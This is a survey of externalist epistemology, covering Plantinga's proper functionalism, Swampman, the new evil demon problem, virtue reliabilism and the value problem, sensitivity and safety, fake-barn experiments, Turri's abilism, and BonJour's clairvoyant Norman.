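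The requirement that the faculties aim at truth prevents useful illusions from counting as knowledge. People with a dangerous illness may be built to feel more confident of recovery than the statistics allow, because confidence helps them survive. If nine patients in ten die and one of them firmly expects to live, nothing has malfunctioned, but the patient doesn't know that they will live, even if they do. Plantinga also considers the reverse case, in which the illness disables the optimistic mechanism and the patient soberly concludes that the chances of survival are one in ten. Part of the patient's mind has failed, but this belief has warrant because the part that aims at truth is still working.

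The third condition is needed because a designer may be incompetent. A well-meaning but inexperienced angel might try to create rational creatures but do it so badly that nearly everything they believe is false. Their faculties would work exactly as designed, in the environment they were designed for, and the angel would have meant them to reach the truth. But any true beliefs they formed would be true only by luck.

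Plantinga requires a process to be reliable as well as designed to reach the truth. He calls reliability, his third condition, the important truth in reliabilism, and disagrees with reliabilists only about whether it is enough. He doesn't require anyone to have checked the faculties, and in his Alpha Centauri example a check-up doesn't help.

### Where the plan comes from

Plantinga believes that God designed human beings, but his theory allows that a design plan may come from God, evolution or both. He also argued that there is no satisfactory account of proper function in purely natural terms. Boyce and Moon note in *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism* that he said this further view "is not really part of the epistemology", and that someone could reject this view and still accept his theory of knowledge.

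Ruth Millikan and Peter Graham do reject it. They explain functions by natural selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals with hearts survived and passed them on, so pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart is still supposed to pump, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. (Graham's theory concerns what he calls epistemic entitlement, and when he uses the word "warrant" he means something that comes in several grades.)

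Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures to survive and reproduce, but it could still give a faculty the purpose of producing true beliefs. Plantinga's distinction between near and remote purposes helps explain how. A heart contributes to survival by pumping. Eyesight could likewise contribute to survival by giving animals true beliefs about food and predators, and true belief would then be its near purpose. The sick patient's optimism, by contrast, helps whether or not it is true. Whether a particular faculty survived because it was accurate is a factual question about the past, and someone who accepts the evolutionary account has to wait for the answer.

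Millikan also required that a belief reach the truth in the way that explains the faculty's past successes. Boyce and Moon give an example like one of hers. Micha sees what looks like a vase on a pedestal. The pedestal is really a projector, and he is seeing a hologram of a real vase hidden inside it. The projector shows whatever is in the hidden compartment, so it is no accident that his belief is true. He still doesn't know that there is a vase in front of him, and Millikan's requirement explains why, since human eyesight's past successes did not come from responding to holograms.

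### The towed van

In 1993 Plantinga thought that Gettier's problem was mainly a problem for internalists, and that small additions to his own theory would deal with the rest. By 2000 he had constructed a counterexample himself. He drives his Chevrolet van to a Notre Dame football game and thoughtlessly parks in the coach's reserved space. The coach's staff tow the van away and destroy it. Meanwhile, he has won another Chevrolet van in a competition but hasn't heard yet. Someone asks what he drives, and he truthfully says that he owns a Chevrolet van.

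His belief isn't knowledge, but he seems to meet all four conditions. His mind is working well, and an Indiana football stadium is a normal environment for it. If the coach's staff had been less zealous, he would have formed the same belief in the same way, and it would have been knowledge. The stopped clock is a similar case, since the person who glances at it is also in good health and in a normal environment.

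Plantinga therefore divided the environment in two. The large-scale environment includes light, air, other people and the regularities of nature. The small-scale environment is the particular situation in which someone forms a belief, and he now required that it not be misleading either. "Misleading" proved hard to define. He first proposed, roughly, that a situation isn't misleading if no undetected fact in it would make the belief improbable when added to the facts the person can detect. But Thad Botham described someone who sees Paul across the street and correctly believes that it is Paul. At that moment Paul's uncle, thousands of miles away in London, is lying to a friend that Paul has an identical twin who is visiting Paul. The uncle's remark makes it less probable that the man across the street is Paul, but it is absurd to think that it deprives the observer of knowledge.

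Boyce and Plantinga suggest instead that a person has knowledge only if nothing in the situation rules out what their faculties take for granted, such as that the clock is running or that the van still exists. They admit that they can't say exactly what it means to take something for granted, and they expect further counterexamples. They add, fairly, that no rival has a complete solution to Gettier's problem either. But the van example weakens their case against those rivals. They argued that only a design plan can explain what makes a true belief accidental, yet in this example something in the car park makes the belief accidentally true, even though the person's mind follows a good plan perfectly.

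### Swampman

The van example suggests that Plantinga's original conditions aren't sufficient. The best-known objection is that proper function isn't necessary. In 1993 Ernest Sosa borrowed a thought experiment from Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and obliterates Davidson, who is standing beside it. By chance, the tree's molecules rearrange themselves into an exact duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman sees a tree and believes there is a tree in front of him. Nobody designed him and he has no ancestors, so he seems to have no design plan. Yet his eyes and brain work exactly as Davidson's did, and Sosa thought that Swampman could have warranted beliefs "not long after creation if not right away".

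Plantinga and Graham both doubt that Swampman is possible, for different reasons. Some philosophers who explain the content of thoughts by their biological function doubt that Swampman could have beliefs. These replies leave the theory intact, but they depend on claims about persons or thoughts that are at least as controversial as the theory.

Plantinga has also suggested that Swampman might acquire a design plan by accident, which would let him know things. But James Taylor pointed out that if a creature can have a design plan without a designer or a history of selection, it is hard to see what the plan adds to the reliability of its faculties. Plantinga's reply therefore comes close to giving up the view that knowledge requires a designed process. Graham gives up less by suggesting that a change to someone's visual system might acquire a function if feedback from its results explains why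 the change persists. Swampman's eyesight could acquire a function in the same way, with a shorter history replacing the evolutionary one. He would know nothing at first, but he might come to know things within his lifetime.

Michael Bergmann tries to explain the intuition away. He argues that people approve of Swampman's beliefs only because they seem to be fitting responses to his experiences, and that they seem fitting only because people tacitly think of him as a properly functioning human being. Boyce and Plantinga deny that Swampman knows. They say that because there is no way he is supposed to form beliefs, he reaches the truth by accident even if he does so every time. This reply leaves the theory intact but rejects a verdict that many people find obvious.

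Boyce and Moon try to undermine that verdict in *In Defense of Proper Functionalism* (2016). They think it rests on the principle that if one creature's belief has warrant, and another creature forms the same belief in the same way in similar surroundings, then the other creature's belief has warrant too. Their counterexample involves Billy, an infant in a laboratory. Human infants normally expect a hidden object to go on existing, but a birth defect makes Billy believe that a red ball has stopped existing when it rolls behind a screen. In this laboratory he is right, because a laser behind the screen destroys every red ball as soon as it is out of sight. Billy doesn't seem to know that the ball is gone. But Boyce and Moon argue that a creature of another species could know this by forming the same belief in the same way in the same laboratory, if that response were appropriate for its species.

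Jeff Tolly replied that Billy's belief may lack warrant only because his way of forming it is unreliable. If the scientists are going to release him in a week, he will soon be wrong about red balls very often. If they are going to keep him for life, it is much less obvious that he lacks knowledge. Boyce and Moon answered with Sally, an ordinary infant at home, whom the same scientists will kidnap in a week. When a red ball rolls behind the sofa, Sally surely knows that it still exists, although her expectation will be wrong in the laboratory as often as Billy's is wrong outside it.

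This is a good answer. Both infants are reliable if only their present surroundings count, and neither is if the coming months count too. To tell the infants apart, a reliabilist has to judge both by the surroundings normal for human beings, so it matters what makes those surroundings normal.

### Faculties that improve by accident

*What really lives in the swamp* reports that philosophers of science are unsure what to learn from such fantastical creatures. Tolly's case of Liz is less outlandish. A few hard blows to her eye sockets alter her eyes and brain so that she can tell apart twice as many shades of colour as anyone else. She seems to know which shades she is seeing, but her eyes no longer work as they are supposed to.

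Boyce and Moon reply that whether she knows depends on what the blows did. If they only let more information into her brain, which then adapts to it as a healthy brain should, she knows, because properly working parts of her mind explain why she gets the colours right. If the blows instead rewired her brain at random, and the new wiring is accurate by pure chance, they say she doesn't know. So they require only some of the faculties behind a belief to work properly, as long as this proper working and the quality of the design plan explain why the belief is true.

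Boyce and Moon support their verdict about random rewiring, and about Swampman, with the example of a clock. Gloria has looked at the same clock every day and has always found it right. One of her sisters takes it down, spins the hands and hangs it up again without checking it. By luck, the hands land on the correct time. Gloria looks at the clock a moment later and concludes that it is almost noon. Most people will say that she doesn't know what time it is. Boyce and Moon argue that she wouldn't know the time if she looked three hours later either, even though the clock would have been running accurately all afternoon, because it was set correctly only by luck.

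The comparison is weaker than it looks. Gloria trusts the clock because of its record, which her sister has made irrelevant, whereas Swampman isn't relying on an outdated record when he sees a tree. Besides, if the clock keeps good time for ten more years and Gloria catches every train by it, she surely knows the time by then. Boyce and Moon could reply that her new experience of the clock supplies the missing connection. But that would mean a lucky start can stop mattering, and it is unclear why it should always matter for Liz, whose colour vision will also keep working.

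Plantinga himself was less strict. William Hasker had described Geoffrey, who is blind because of a random mutation but whose brain now registers magnetic fields well enough for him to find his way around the neighbourhood. Plantinga first replied that the mutation may have given Geoffrey a new design plan. If it hasn't, he thought, Geoffrey is like a radio that picks up more distant stations after a small rock has fallen on it. The radio does what it is for, but not in the way its designer planned, and nobody is sure whether to call it broken. He concluded, in Aristotle's words, that Geoffrey "in a manner" knows where he is, and "in a manner not". This fits most people's hesitation about the case, but in saying it Plantinga concedes that a faculty can do much of what matters for knowledge without following a plan.

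### The new evil demon problem

Descartes imagined an evil demon who deceived him about everything, and asked how he could be certain of anything. In 1983 Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen used a similar demon to test theories of justification. Suppose a demon produces all the experiences of a group of people. They have exactly the experiences that people on Earth have and respond to them in the same ways, but nearly everything they believe about their surroundings is false. For example, one of them seems to see a table and believes that there is a table, but there is no table.

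Perception is unreliable in the demon's world, so on Goldman's theory the victims' perceptual beliefs are unjustified. But it is hard to see what else they ought to believe. They seem to be as justified as anyone on Earth would be, and merely unlucky. The case does no harm to the claim that knowledge requires reliability, since everyone agrees that the victims don't know there is a table. It threatens the claim that justification requires it. (Goldman's later approved-list theory explains why people judge the victims to be justified, by pointing out that perception is a process they already approve of.)

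One answer is to judge a process by how it performs in normal conditions. Jarrett Leplin calls a process reliable if it would never yield false beliefs in such conditions, and Graham also appeals to them. Normal conditions for eyesight don't include demons, so the victims use a reliable process in abnormal conditions. This answer needs an account of "normal". If normal conditions are the most common ones, deception by the demon is normal in the demon's world. If they are the conditions in which eyesight acquired its function, the answer works for people the demon recently captured, but not for a population that has lived under demons from the beginning.

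Sosa and Juan Comesaña instead distinguish two ways of being reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on Comesaña's proposal "the victim is justified" can mean that the victim's process is reliable in the actual world, or that it is reliable in the victim's own world. The first claim is true and the second false, which explains why people are inclined both to call the victim justified and to deny it. On this view, whether the victims are justified depends on which world is actual, not on how they came to have their faculties. If a demon is deceiving the readers of this example, perception isn't reliable in the actual world, and the victims aren't justified in either sense. Yet people don't seem to need to rule out that a demon is deceiving them before they judge that the victims are justified.

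Bergmann answers with his own theory of justification, which keeps Plantinga's first three conditions, drops the one about the environment, and adds that the believer must not take the belief to be defeated. A victim whose mind follows a design plan like a human being's is therefore justified in believing that there is a table. The belief is still connected to truth, because the same way of forming beliefs would be reliable in the environment the plan is meant for. This theory keeps more of the original intuition than Goldman's does, without making justification depend on experience alone.

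Todd Long objects that some victims could have the same experiences and form the same beliefs as the others while violating their own design plan. On Bergmann's theory they aren't justified, but they seem just as justified as the others. Bergmann treats them like Swampman, and says that they seem justified only to someone who imagines them as functioning properly. The reply is consistent, but it is awkward for Bergmann to use the intuition against Goldman and then explain it away in cases that proper functionalism can't accommodate.

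Chris Tucker raises a different objection to Bergmann. "If it rained, the road is wet; it didn't rain; so the road is dry" is bad logic, since a burst pipe could have wetted the road. But in some circumstances reasoning of this form usually reaches the truth, and a good design plan aimed at truth could call for it there. It is strange to say that such a fallacy could justify a belief. In Bergmann's defence, the feeling of pressing on a table has no logical connection to the belief that the table is hard, yet it justifies that belief. If design explains this, perhaps other kinds of minds could have justifying responses that look bizarre to humans. That seems easier to accept for sensations than for arguments, since people can see what is wrong with the argument about the road.

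The remaining answer is to deny that the victims are justified. Timothy Williamson suggests that a person's evidence is what they know. Since the victims know less than people on Earth do, they have less evidence, even though everything seems the same to them. Philosophers who give this answer usually allow the victims some lesser merit. Duncan Pritchard calls their beliefs blameless, and Jack Lyons notes that the victims still reason by conditionally reliable processes. The answer keeps the theory simple, but blamelessness doesn't account for differences between victims. Suppose one victim looks carefully before believing anything, and another can't help jumping to conclusions. Neither is to blame, and both are nearly always wrong, but the careful one seems to be doing better. Lyons can explain this only if they differ in how they reason, not just in how carefully they look.

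All these answers except Comesaña's and the outright denial either make the victims' justification depend on where their faculties came from or could easily do so once someone explains what "normal" means.

### Whether the past of a faculty matters

Goldman's theory is also historical, but it concerns the history of the belief. Ines's April memory was justified because she had really seen snow in January. How she came to have eyes that can see snow makes no difference on Goldman's theory, but proper functionalists think it matters. The two theories therefore give different results when a faculty's reliability is not in doubt. By hypothesis, Swampman's eyes are as good as Davidson's and would work wherever Davidson's would have. On Goldman's theory, his belief that there is a tree in front of him is justified as soon as he forms it.

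A faculty's history is normally worth knowing because it is evidence of how the faculty will work in the future. An eye that evolution has shaped over millions of years is more likely to be reliable than one that lightning has just assembled. But someone who already knows that the two eyes are equally reliable doesn't need this evidence. The proper functionalist must therefore think that history matters for another reason, which is that it determines whether a faculty reaches the truth through good design or through lasting luck.

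*Swampman goes to the doctor* uses two dialogues to raise a parallel question in medicine, whether a living being can have a disorder purely because of its present structure. It finds that evolutionary history is central to theories of disorder but less obviously relevant to everyday medical practice. A doctor who found a blocked artery in Swampman's chest would presumably treat it without asking about his ancestors. If the doctor is right to call his heart diseased, there is a way his heart is supposed to work, even though it has no past. The same could then be true of his eyes, and he could know that there is a tree in front of him. But the proper functionalist would have to explain, without appealing to history, what a design plan adds beyond the reliability of his eyes.

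## The view that the success must come from the knower's ability

Goldman and Plantinga both judge a belief by the process that produced it, though Plantinga also requires that the process follow a good design. Linda Zagzebski objects that neither can explain why knowledge is worth more than a belief that merely happens to be true. Virtue reliabilists, led by Ernest Sosa and John Greco, think they can explain this. They hold that a person who knows something has reached the truth through their own ability and deserves credit for it, as an archer does for a skilful shot.

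### Why knowledge is worth more than a true belief

A reliable espresso machine is good to have because espresso is good. But once the coffee is in the cup, it tastes the same whether the machine makes good coffee every morning or has managed it for the first time today. Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003), uses this example to explain what she calls the value problem. If reliable eyesight is good only because it gives people true beliefs, then a belief that is already true gets no better by coming from reliable eyesight. Reliability has no value of its own either, since nobody wants a tap that drips reliably. (Other philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability.)

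Proper design doesn't explain why knowledge is better than true belief either, because a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a machine that works as intended. Zagzebski argues that even if proper function were valuable for its own sake, a cause doesn't automatically pass its value on to its effect. Some internalists have the same problem. In 1985 BonJour wrote that justification is valuable only as a means to truth, but if so, it adds no value to a belief that is already true.

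One could instead deny that knowledge is better than true belief, as Crispin Sartwell did in 1992. People who aren't sure whether a belief is true have reason to care where it came from, and perhaps that is the only reason they value knowledge so highly. But then it shouldn't matter whether someone knew or guessed once the belief has turned out to be true, and most philosophers think it does.

Goldman and Erik Olsson replied in 2009 that a reliably formed true belief makes further true beliefs more likely. Suppose Marta and Owen are driving through an unfamiliar town, and each has a satnav that correctly directs them left at the first junction. Marta's satnav is right at 90% of junctions and Owen's at 50%. If they follow their satnavs through four more junctions, Marta can expect 3.6 more true beliefs and Owen 2. The chance that all four beliefs are true is about 66% for Marta and 6% for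 Owen, assuming that errors at different junctions are independent. Likewise, a good cup of coffee from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good.

Olsson (2009) answered objections to this proposal in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*. The proposal relies on four empirical assumptions, which Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2023) examine in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem*. In the example, the assumptions are that the drivers will meet more junctions, will still have their satnavs when they do, will keep using them unless something seems to have gone wrong, and will find them about as reliable at the new junctions as at the old one. If Marta's battery dies after the first turn, her true belief brings no advantage, though she seems to have known which way to go. Goldman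 and Olsson can accept this, because they claim only that knowledge is usually worth more.

A more serious objection is that the first belief does not help cause the later ones. Suppose Owen has a second satnav as good as Marta's and switches to it after the first junction. He can expect as many true beliefs as she can, although he was only lucky at the first turn. The advantage comes from having a good satnav, and Marta's first belief is at most a sign that she has one. Critics have also argued that people keep using a method because they think it has worked, so the future benefits may depend on the believer having some view about the method, which is a requirement reliabilists wanted to avoid.

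Goldman and Olsson also replied that people may have come to value reliable processes for their own sake, just as they do good motives. People first value good motives because they tend to lead to good actions, and later value them even when the action fails. This could well be true, but it only explains why people think that knowledge is better and doesn't show that they are right. More recently, Goldberg's *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem* has appealed to the modal properties of reliably formed beliefs, meaning how they would fare in other possible circumstances.

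### Accurate, adroit and apt

In 2007 Sosa compared a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the skill. If one gust of wind blows a well-shot arrow off course and another blows it back into the bullseye, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt.

Sosa calls a belief accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from a competence (a disposition to get things right in suitable conditions), and apt if it is true because of that competence. He holds that basic knowledge is apt belief, and that a higher grade, reflective knowledge, also requires a view about one's own competence. Greco similarly holds that knowledge is success from ability, and that the ability must be an important part of the explanation of why the person is right.

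This view gives a simple diagnosis of Gettier's case. Smith reasons well and his conclusion is true, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, not because of his reasoning. The demon's victims form adroit beliefs that aren't accurate, so on this view they can be skilful without knowing anything about their surroundings. Greco can also explain why Sam doesn't know that he has a brain lesion. An ability has to be a stable part of the person's cognitive character and work together with their other faculties, and a lesion that produces one odd true belief doesn't meet that condition. It is less clear how well a faculty has to fit in with the others to count as an ability.

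An ability can satisfy these conditions whatever its origin, so Sosa can credit Swampman with knowledge. In this respect virtue reliabilists are closer to Goldman than to Plantinga. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, virtue reliabilists count faculties such as vision and memory as intellectual virtues, while virtue responsibilists use the term for good intellectual character.

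Sosa and Greco answer the value problem by saying that an achievement is better than a lucky success. Zagzebski points out that crediting an espresso machine for its coffee doesn't make the coffee taste any better. Their answer works only if a belief isn't the believer's product in the way that coffee is the machine's, and she notes that Sosa himself keeps describing beliefs as outputs. She suggests that believing is more like acting. A person's motive can make a kind act better because the act is part of what the person does, and love of the truth can likewise make a belief better.

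Zagzebski's suggestion fits a historian who spends years on a question better than it fits someone who opens the curtains and sees snow. Ines would believe that it had snowed whether or not she loved the truth. Sosa's theory doesn't need that motive, though. A dance is better for being skilful, even if the dancer is bored, because the skill is in the dance itself. If seeing that it has snowed is a performance in this sense, its skill could make it better too. It may not be much better, since people don't usually admire each other for noticing that it has snowed.

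### Directions from a stranger

Jennifer Lackey objected in 2007 that people don't deserve credit for everything they know. In her example, Morris gets off a train in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The stranger knows the city well and gives him perfect directions, which Morris believes. Morris now seems to know where the tower is. But the stranger's knowledge of the city does far more to explain why Morris's belief is true than any ability of Morris's own.

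Lackey presents this as a dilemma. If Morris doesn't deserve credit, then knowledge doesn't require credit. If he does deserve it, merely for understanding a stranger and believing what he hears, then the standard is so low that Smith may meet it too, because Smith listened to the company's president, counted the coins correctly and reasoned without a mistake.

Sosa and Greco reply that several people can share the credit for a success. A footballer who taps in a brilliant pass has scored a goal, even though a teammate did most of the work. Morris also contributes something if he wouldn't have believed a small child or someone who was obviously drunk. If he would have believed anyone, it is less obvious that he knows where the tower is.

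This is a reasonable defence of the claim that knowledge requires some ability, and it separates Morris from Smith, whose skill doesn't connect him with the fact that makes his belief true. But it weakens the answer to the value problem. If a small share of the credit is enough for knowledge, then the believer's credit adds little value to much of what people know, since so much of it comes from others.

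### Sensitivity and safety

Other philosophers have tried to rule out lucky true beliefs by asking what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the two best-known conditions of this kind, which are easy to write in symbols. Let B(p) mean that a person believes p, and let "A □→ C" mean that if A were true, C would be true.

- Sensitivity: ¬p □→ ¬B(p). If p were false, the person wouldn't believe it.
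- Safety: B(p) □→ p. If the person were to believe p, it would be true.

In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed the sensitivity condition, which says that a person knows p only if they would not believe p if it were false. The person who reads 9:12 from the stopped clock fails this condition, because he would still have believed it was 9:12 if it had been 9:10. Someone reading a working clock would have believed something else. Nozick also required that the person use the same method in the imagined situation, and that they still believe p in slightly different situations where p is true.

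Under the sensitivity condition, Ines knows that there is snow outside her window, because if there were none, she would normally see bare ground. But she doesn't know that no demon is deceiving her, because she would still believe this if one were. Nozick accepted both results, although real snow that she can see rules out the demon. Most philosophers find it hard to believe that someone could know something and be unable to know an obvious consequence of it.

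Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard prefer some version of safety. Sensitivity depends on the closest situations in which p is false, however remote, whereas safety depends only on situations close to the actual one, so the two conditions differ even though their formulas look alike. Sosa illustrated the difference with a bag of rubbish that he drops down a chute in his apartment building. He believes it will soon be in the basement. If it had got stuck, he would still have believed this, so his belief isn't sensitive. But the chute works well and the bag could not easily have got stuck, so his belief is safe, and he surely knows where the bag is going.

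The safety formula needs adjusting for mathematical beliefs, because a true theorem couldn't have been false, so even a lucky guess that it is true satisfies the formula. Defenders of safety therefore ask whether the same way of forming beliefs could easily have produced a false belief about some similar question, a test that someone who guesses at theorems fails.

### A ticket that almost certainly lost

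Rosa has one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't heard the result. Because of the odds, she believes that her ticket lost, and she is right. Anyone who formed the same belief about every ticket would be right 999,999 times out of a million. Few processes are this reliable, yet most philosophers deny that she knows her ticket lost. If she did know, she could sensibly throw it away without checking.

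Now suppose Rosa reads a football score in a newspaper that misprints one score in 10,000. She is a hundred times more likely to be wrong about the score than about her ticket, but if the score is correct, people ordinarily say she knows it. So a high enough probability of being right can't be all that matters.

Safety offers an explanation. Rosa's ticket would have won if a few balls in a machine had fallen differently, so in a situation very like the actual one she forms the same belief and is wrong. For the score to have been wrong, someone had to make a mistake and someone else had to miss it, which Pritchard would count as a bigger departure from what happened. Rosa's belief about the ticket also fails the sensitivity condition, since she would have believed that it had lost even if it had won.

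The explanation needs a strict version of safety. Pritchard at first required a belief to be true in nearly all close situations, but Rosa's belief meets that requirement. He later added that a belief must also be true in all of the very closest situations. The result then depends on a judgement about which situations are close, regardless of how probable they are. A misprint may seem remote only because people already think the newspaper's reader has knowledge.

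Juan Comesaña also argued that some knowledge isn't safe. In his example, Judy stands at a crossroads directing people to a Halloween party, and she correctly tells a guest that it is at the house on the left. The host wants to avoid a man called Michael, so he has told Judy to give Michael the same directions if he turns up, and then phone so that the party can move elsewhere. The guest nearly came disguised as Michael. If he had, he would have formed the same belief, and it would have been false. But he didn't, and he seems to know where the party is. Turri explains in *Unreliable Knowledge* that Comesaña still thought knowledge has to be reliable, because reliability needn't mean safety.

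Safety isn't sufficient either. Pritchard describes Temp, who forms beliefs about the temperature of a room by reading a broken thermometer whose readings fluctuate at random. A hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches the reading. Temp couldn't easily be wrong, but he doesn't know the temperature, because his success has nothing to do with his ability. So Pritchard holds that knowledge requires a safe belief whose truth owes enough to the believer's ability.

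### Fake barns

A true belief can also come from the knower's ability without being safe. In 1976 Goldman published the case of a man driving through the countryside who sees a barn in good light and believes it is a barn. He is right, but the area is full of convincing fakes, and he happens to be looking at the only real one. Many philosophers think he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake.

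The man's belief is unsafe, so Pritchard denies that he has knowledge. But his eyes are working well, and he is right because he can recognize a barn. Sosa therefore counts his belief as apt and grants him basic knowledge. Greco avoids this result by saying that abilities are relative to environments. Among so many fakes, the man no longer has the ability to tell barns from other things, just as the expert bird-watcher would lose his ability in a wood full of look-alikes.

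Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (2014), recruited 234 people in the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and in New York parks to find out what people outside philosophy think. Their story used houses instead of barns. Gerald is driving with his son through an area where a tornado destroyed most of the buildings, and the residents have put up house fronts that look real from the road. He points out a cow and then a house that survived the tornado. Some participants read that he had already passed many fakes, and others that he hadn't yet passed any. Half of the participants rated whether Gerald knew he had seen a cow, and the other half whether he knew he had seen a house, on a scale from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows").

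The 169 people who passed the comprehension questions tended to say that Gerald knew in both cases. When he had seen no fakes yet, the average rating was 5.05 for the cow and 4.11 for the house. When he had seen many, the averages were 5.19 and 4.51, so having seen more fakes didn't make people less willing to say that he knew.

The difference between the cow and the house came almost entirely from older participants. People over 30 gave average ratings of 5.34 for the cow and 3.64 for the house, while people aged 30 or under gave 4.93 and 4.89. Colaço and colleagues caution that something correlated with age may explain this, and that it isn't clear how to interpret the middle of such a scale.

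A similar experiment seemed to go further against the philosophers. In *Knowledge and Luck*, Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015) told 135 people about Darrel, an ecologist who sees a red speckled ground squirrel. With no look-alikes around, 81% said he knew there was one in the area. When prairie dogs with the same markings had invaded, but Darrel was looking at a real squirrel, 67% said he knew. When he was looking at a prairie dog, 16% did. The difference between 81% and 67% wasn't statistically significant, and Turri and his colleagues concluded that a threat that fails to stop someone from seeing the truth doesn't significantly affect whether people credit them with knowledge.

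The experiment was too small to support this. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, gave Darrel's story, Gerald's and one about a diamond among fakes to people in 19 countries and regions. They analysed answers from 4,826 participants after excluding almost half, mostly for failing comprehension questions. In Gerald's story, 63% credited him with knowledge when there were no fakes, 50% when he saw a real house among fakes, and 20% when he saw a fake. The corresponding figures were 71%, 60% and 23% for Darrel, and 35%, 18% and 10% for the diamond. Nearby fakes therefore make people less willing to say that someone knows, but the size of the effect varies with the story. The participants' average age was about 25, so the results provide little evidence about the older people who had responded differently in 2014.

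These results don't support treating the fake-barn case as a clear counterexample to Sosa. The public is divided over whether Gerald has knowledge, and in another experiment even specialists in epistemology tended to ascribe knowledge in such cases. An argument for safety is stronger if it starts from the lottery case.

### Abilities that usually fail

A more radical challenge is that knowledge may not require reliability at all. A toddler's first steps are real achievements, though most attempts end in a fall, and hockey players score on only about one shot in ten. In *A New Paradigm for Epistemology*, Turri argues that if knowledge is an achievement, it can probably come from an unreliable ability too. On his view, which he calls abilism, a true belief is knowledge if it comes from an ability to detect the truth, whether or not that ability is reliable. He adds that Goldman's lists of good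 and bad processes fit abilism as well as they fit reliabilism, since perception and memory are abilities and wishful thinking isn't.

Turri tested people's judgments about knowledge in nine online experiments with 1,262 participants. Four compared a reliable and an unreliable version of a character called Alvin, with about 30 people reading each version. In one, Alvin reads the results of a test of his eyesight, which correctly state that 10% (or 90%) of his visual beliefs are true. In another, he has a "very unreliable" (or "very reliable") memory and stops at the dry cleaner's, as his wife had asked him to that morning. Participants then chose whether to say that he knows or that he only thinks so.

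| Alvin's ability | "Knows" when unreliable | "Knows" when reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Eyesight (10% or 90% true) | 75% | 87% |
| Reading (10% or 90% true) | 74% | 74% |
| Memory for an errand | 86% | 88% |
| Memory for driving directions | 77% | 80% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. When Alvin's belief was false, between 6% and 39% of participants said that he knew, so they weren't crediting him with knowledge regardless of whether his belief was true. Those who credited the unreliable Alvin with knowledge in the stories about his eyesight, reading and errand still rated him as unreliable on average, so they had understood the point of the stories.

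Another experiment was about Carolyn, who can sometimes read words shown on a screen for 120 milliseconds. Most people get fewer than 1% of the words right, while Carolyn gets 30% in one version and 90% in the other. The word "corn" appears and she reports it correctly, either by using her ability or by guessing. Turri combined each participant's answer about whether she knew the word with their confidence in that answer to give a score from −6 to 6. When Carolyn used her ability, the average was 3.00 at 30% accuracy and 4.09 at 90%. When she guessed, it was −2.85 and −3.09. In a follow-up with 226 people that used only the 30% version, roughly 70% said that she knew when she used her ability and 15% when she guessed. Most people attributed her success to ability when she used it and to luck when she guessed.

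The contrast between ability and guessing is large, and it supports Sosa and Greco's central idea. The evidence that reliability doesn't matter is weaker. With groups of about 30, a difference such as 75% versus 87% could easily be real. An "unreliable memory" is usually one that forgets things, and a person who often forgets may still be right nearly every time they remember something. In Goldman's terms, such a memory is reliable but lacks power. Carolyn's 30% may similarly combine flashes in which she sees the word clearly and is almost always right with others in which she sees nothing and reports whatever comes to mind. The stories about eyesight and reading do specify that most of Alvin's beliefs are false, but it is hard to imagine someone who misreads nine sentences out of ten yet reads a test report without difficulty.

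*Reliable Knowledge*, a reply to Turri, also disputes the argument from achievements. It grants for the sake of argument that knowledge is a cognitive achievement but contends that his arguments fail anyway. One relevant difference is that a missed shot does a hockey player little harm, whereas a false belief can mislead the believer and everyone they tell.

Reliabilists can't simply dismiss the experiments. Greco has recommended his theory because it explains people's intuitions about knowledge, and Goldman wanted epistemology to start from ordinary concepts. If ordinary people readily ascribe knowledge to someone who is usually wrong, reliabilists lose some of that support. But how people use the word "knows" doesn't settle which beliefs are worth relying on. Edward Craig argued that people have the concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants. Someone who needs to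 find out which word was on the screen would be unwise to rely on Carolyn if she is wrong seven times out of ten, unless she can tell whether she is reading or guessing.

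## The view that the knower needs a reason to trust the process

Anyone deciding whether to rely on Carolyn's reports would want to see her record first. Internalists such as Laurence BonJour and Keith Lehrer think that people need the same kind of reason to rely on themselves. They agree that reliable faculties are good to have, but deny that a person's reliability can justify a belief when the person has no reason to think the belief is likely to be true.

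BonJour connected this demand with the regress of evidence that had worried Armstrong. In *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), he treated externalism as a form of foundationalism, the view that some beliefs are justified without help from other beliefs and support all the rest. Armstrong's thermometer-like beliefs are supposed to be basic in this sense. Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (2013) quotes an objection from BonJour's 1985 book. BonJour argues that the regress arises because a person is supposed to have the reasons for a belief, and it isn't enough that the reasons exist. Externalists drop this requirement for basic beliefs, and BonJour asks what entitles them to do so if they keep it for all other beliefs.

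### Norman

In the book, BonJour describes four clairvoyants. Each comes to believe that the President is in New York City, and each is right because the power is completely reliable in the circumstances. Samantha ignores strong evidence that the President is somewhere else. Casper has often tried to confirm his power and has always failed. Maud's friends have given her a great deal of evidence that nobody has such powers. None of these three seems justified, but an externalist can explain this by saying they all have defeaters.

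BonJour designed the fourth case to avoid that explanation. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. He also has no independent evidence of where the President is. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, without any mental picture or voice. BonJour thinks it is irrational of Norman to accept this. Norman may think he is clairvoyant, but he has no reason to. If he doesn't think so, it is hard to see why he treats his belief about the President as more than a hunch.

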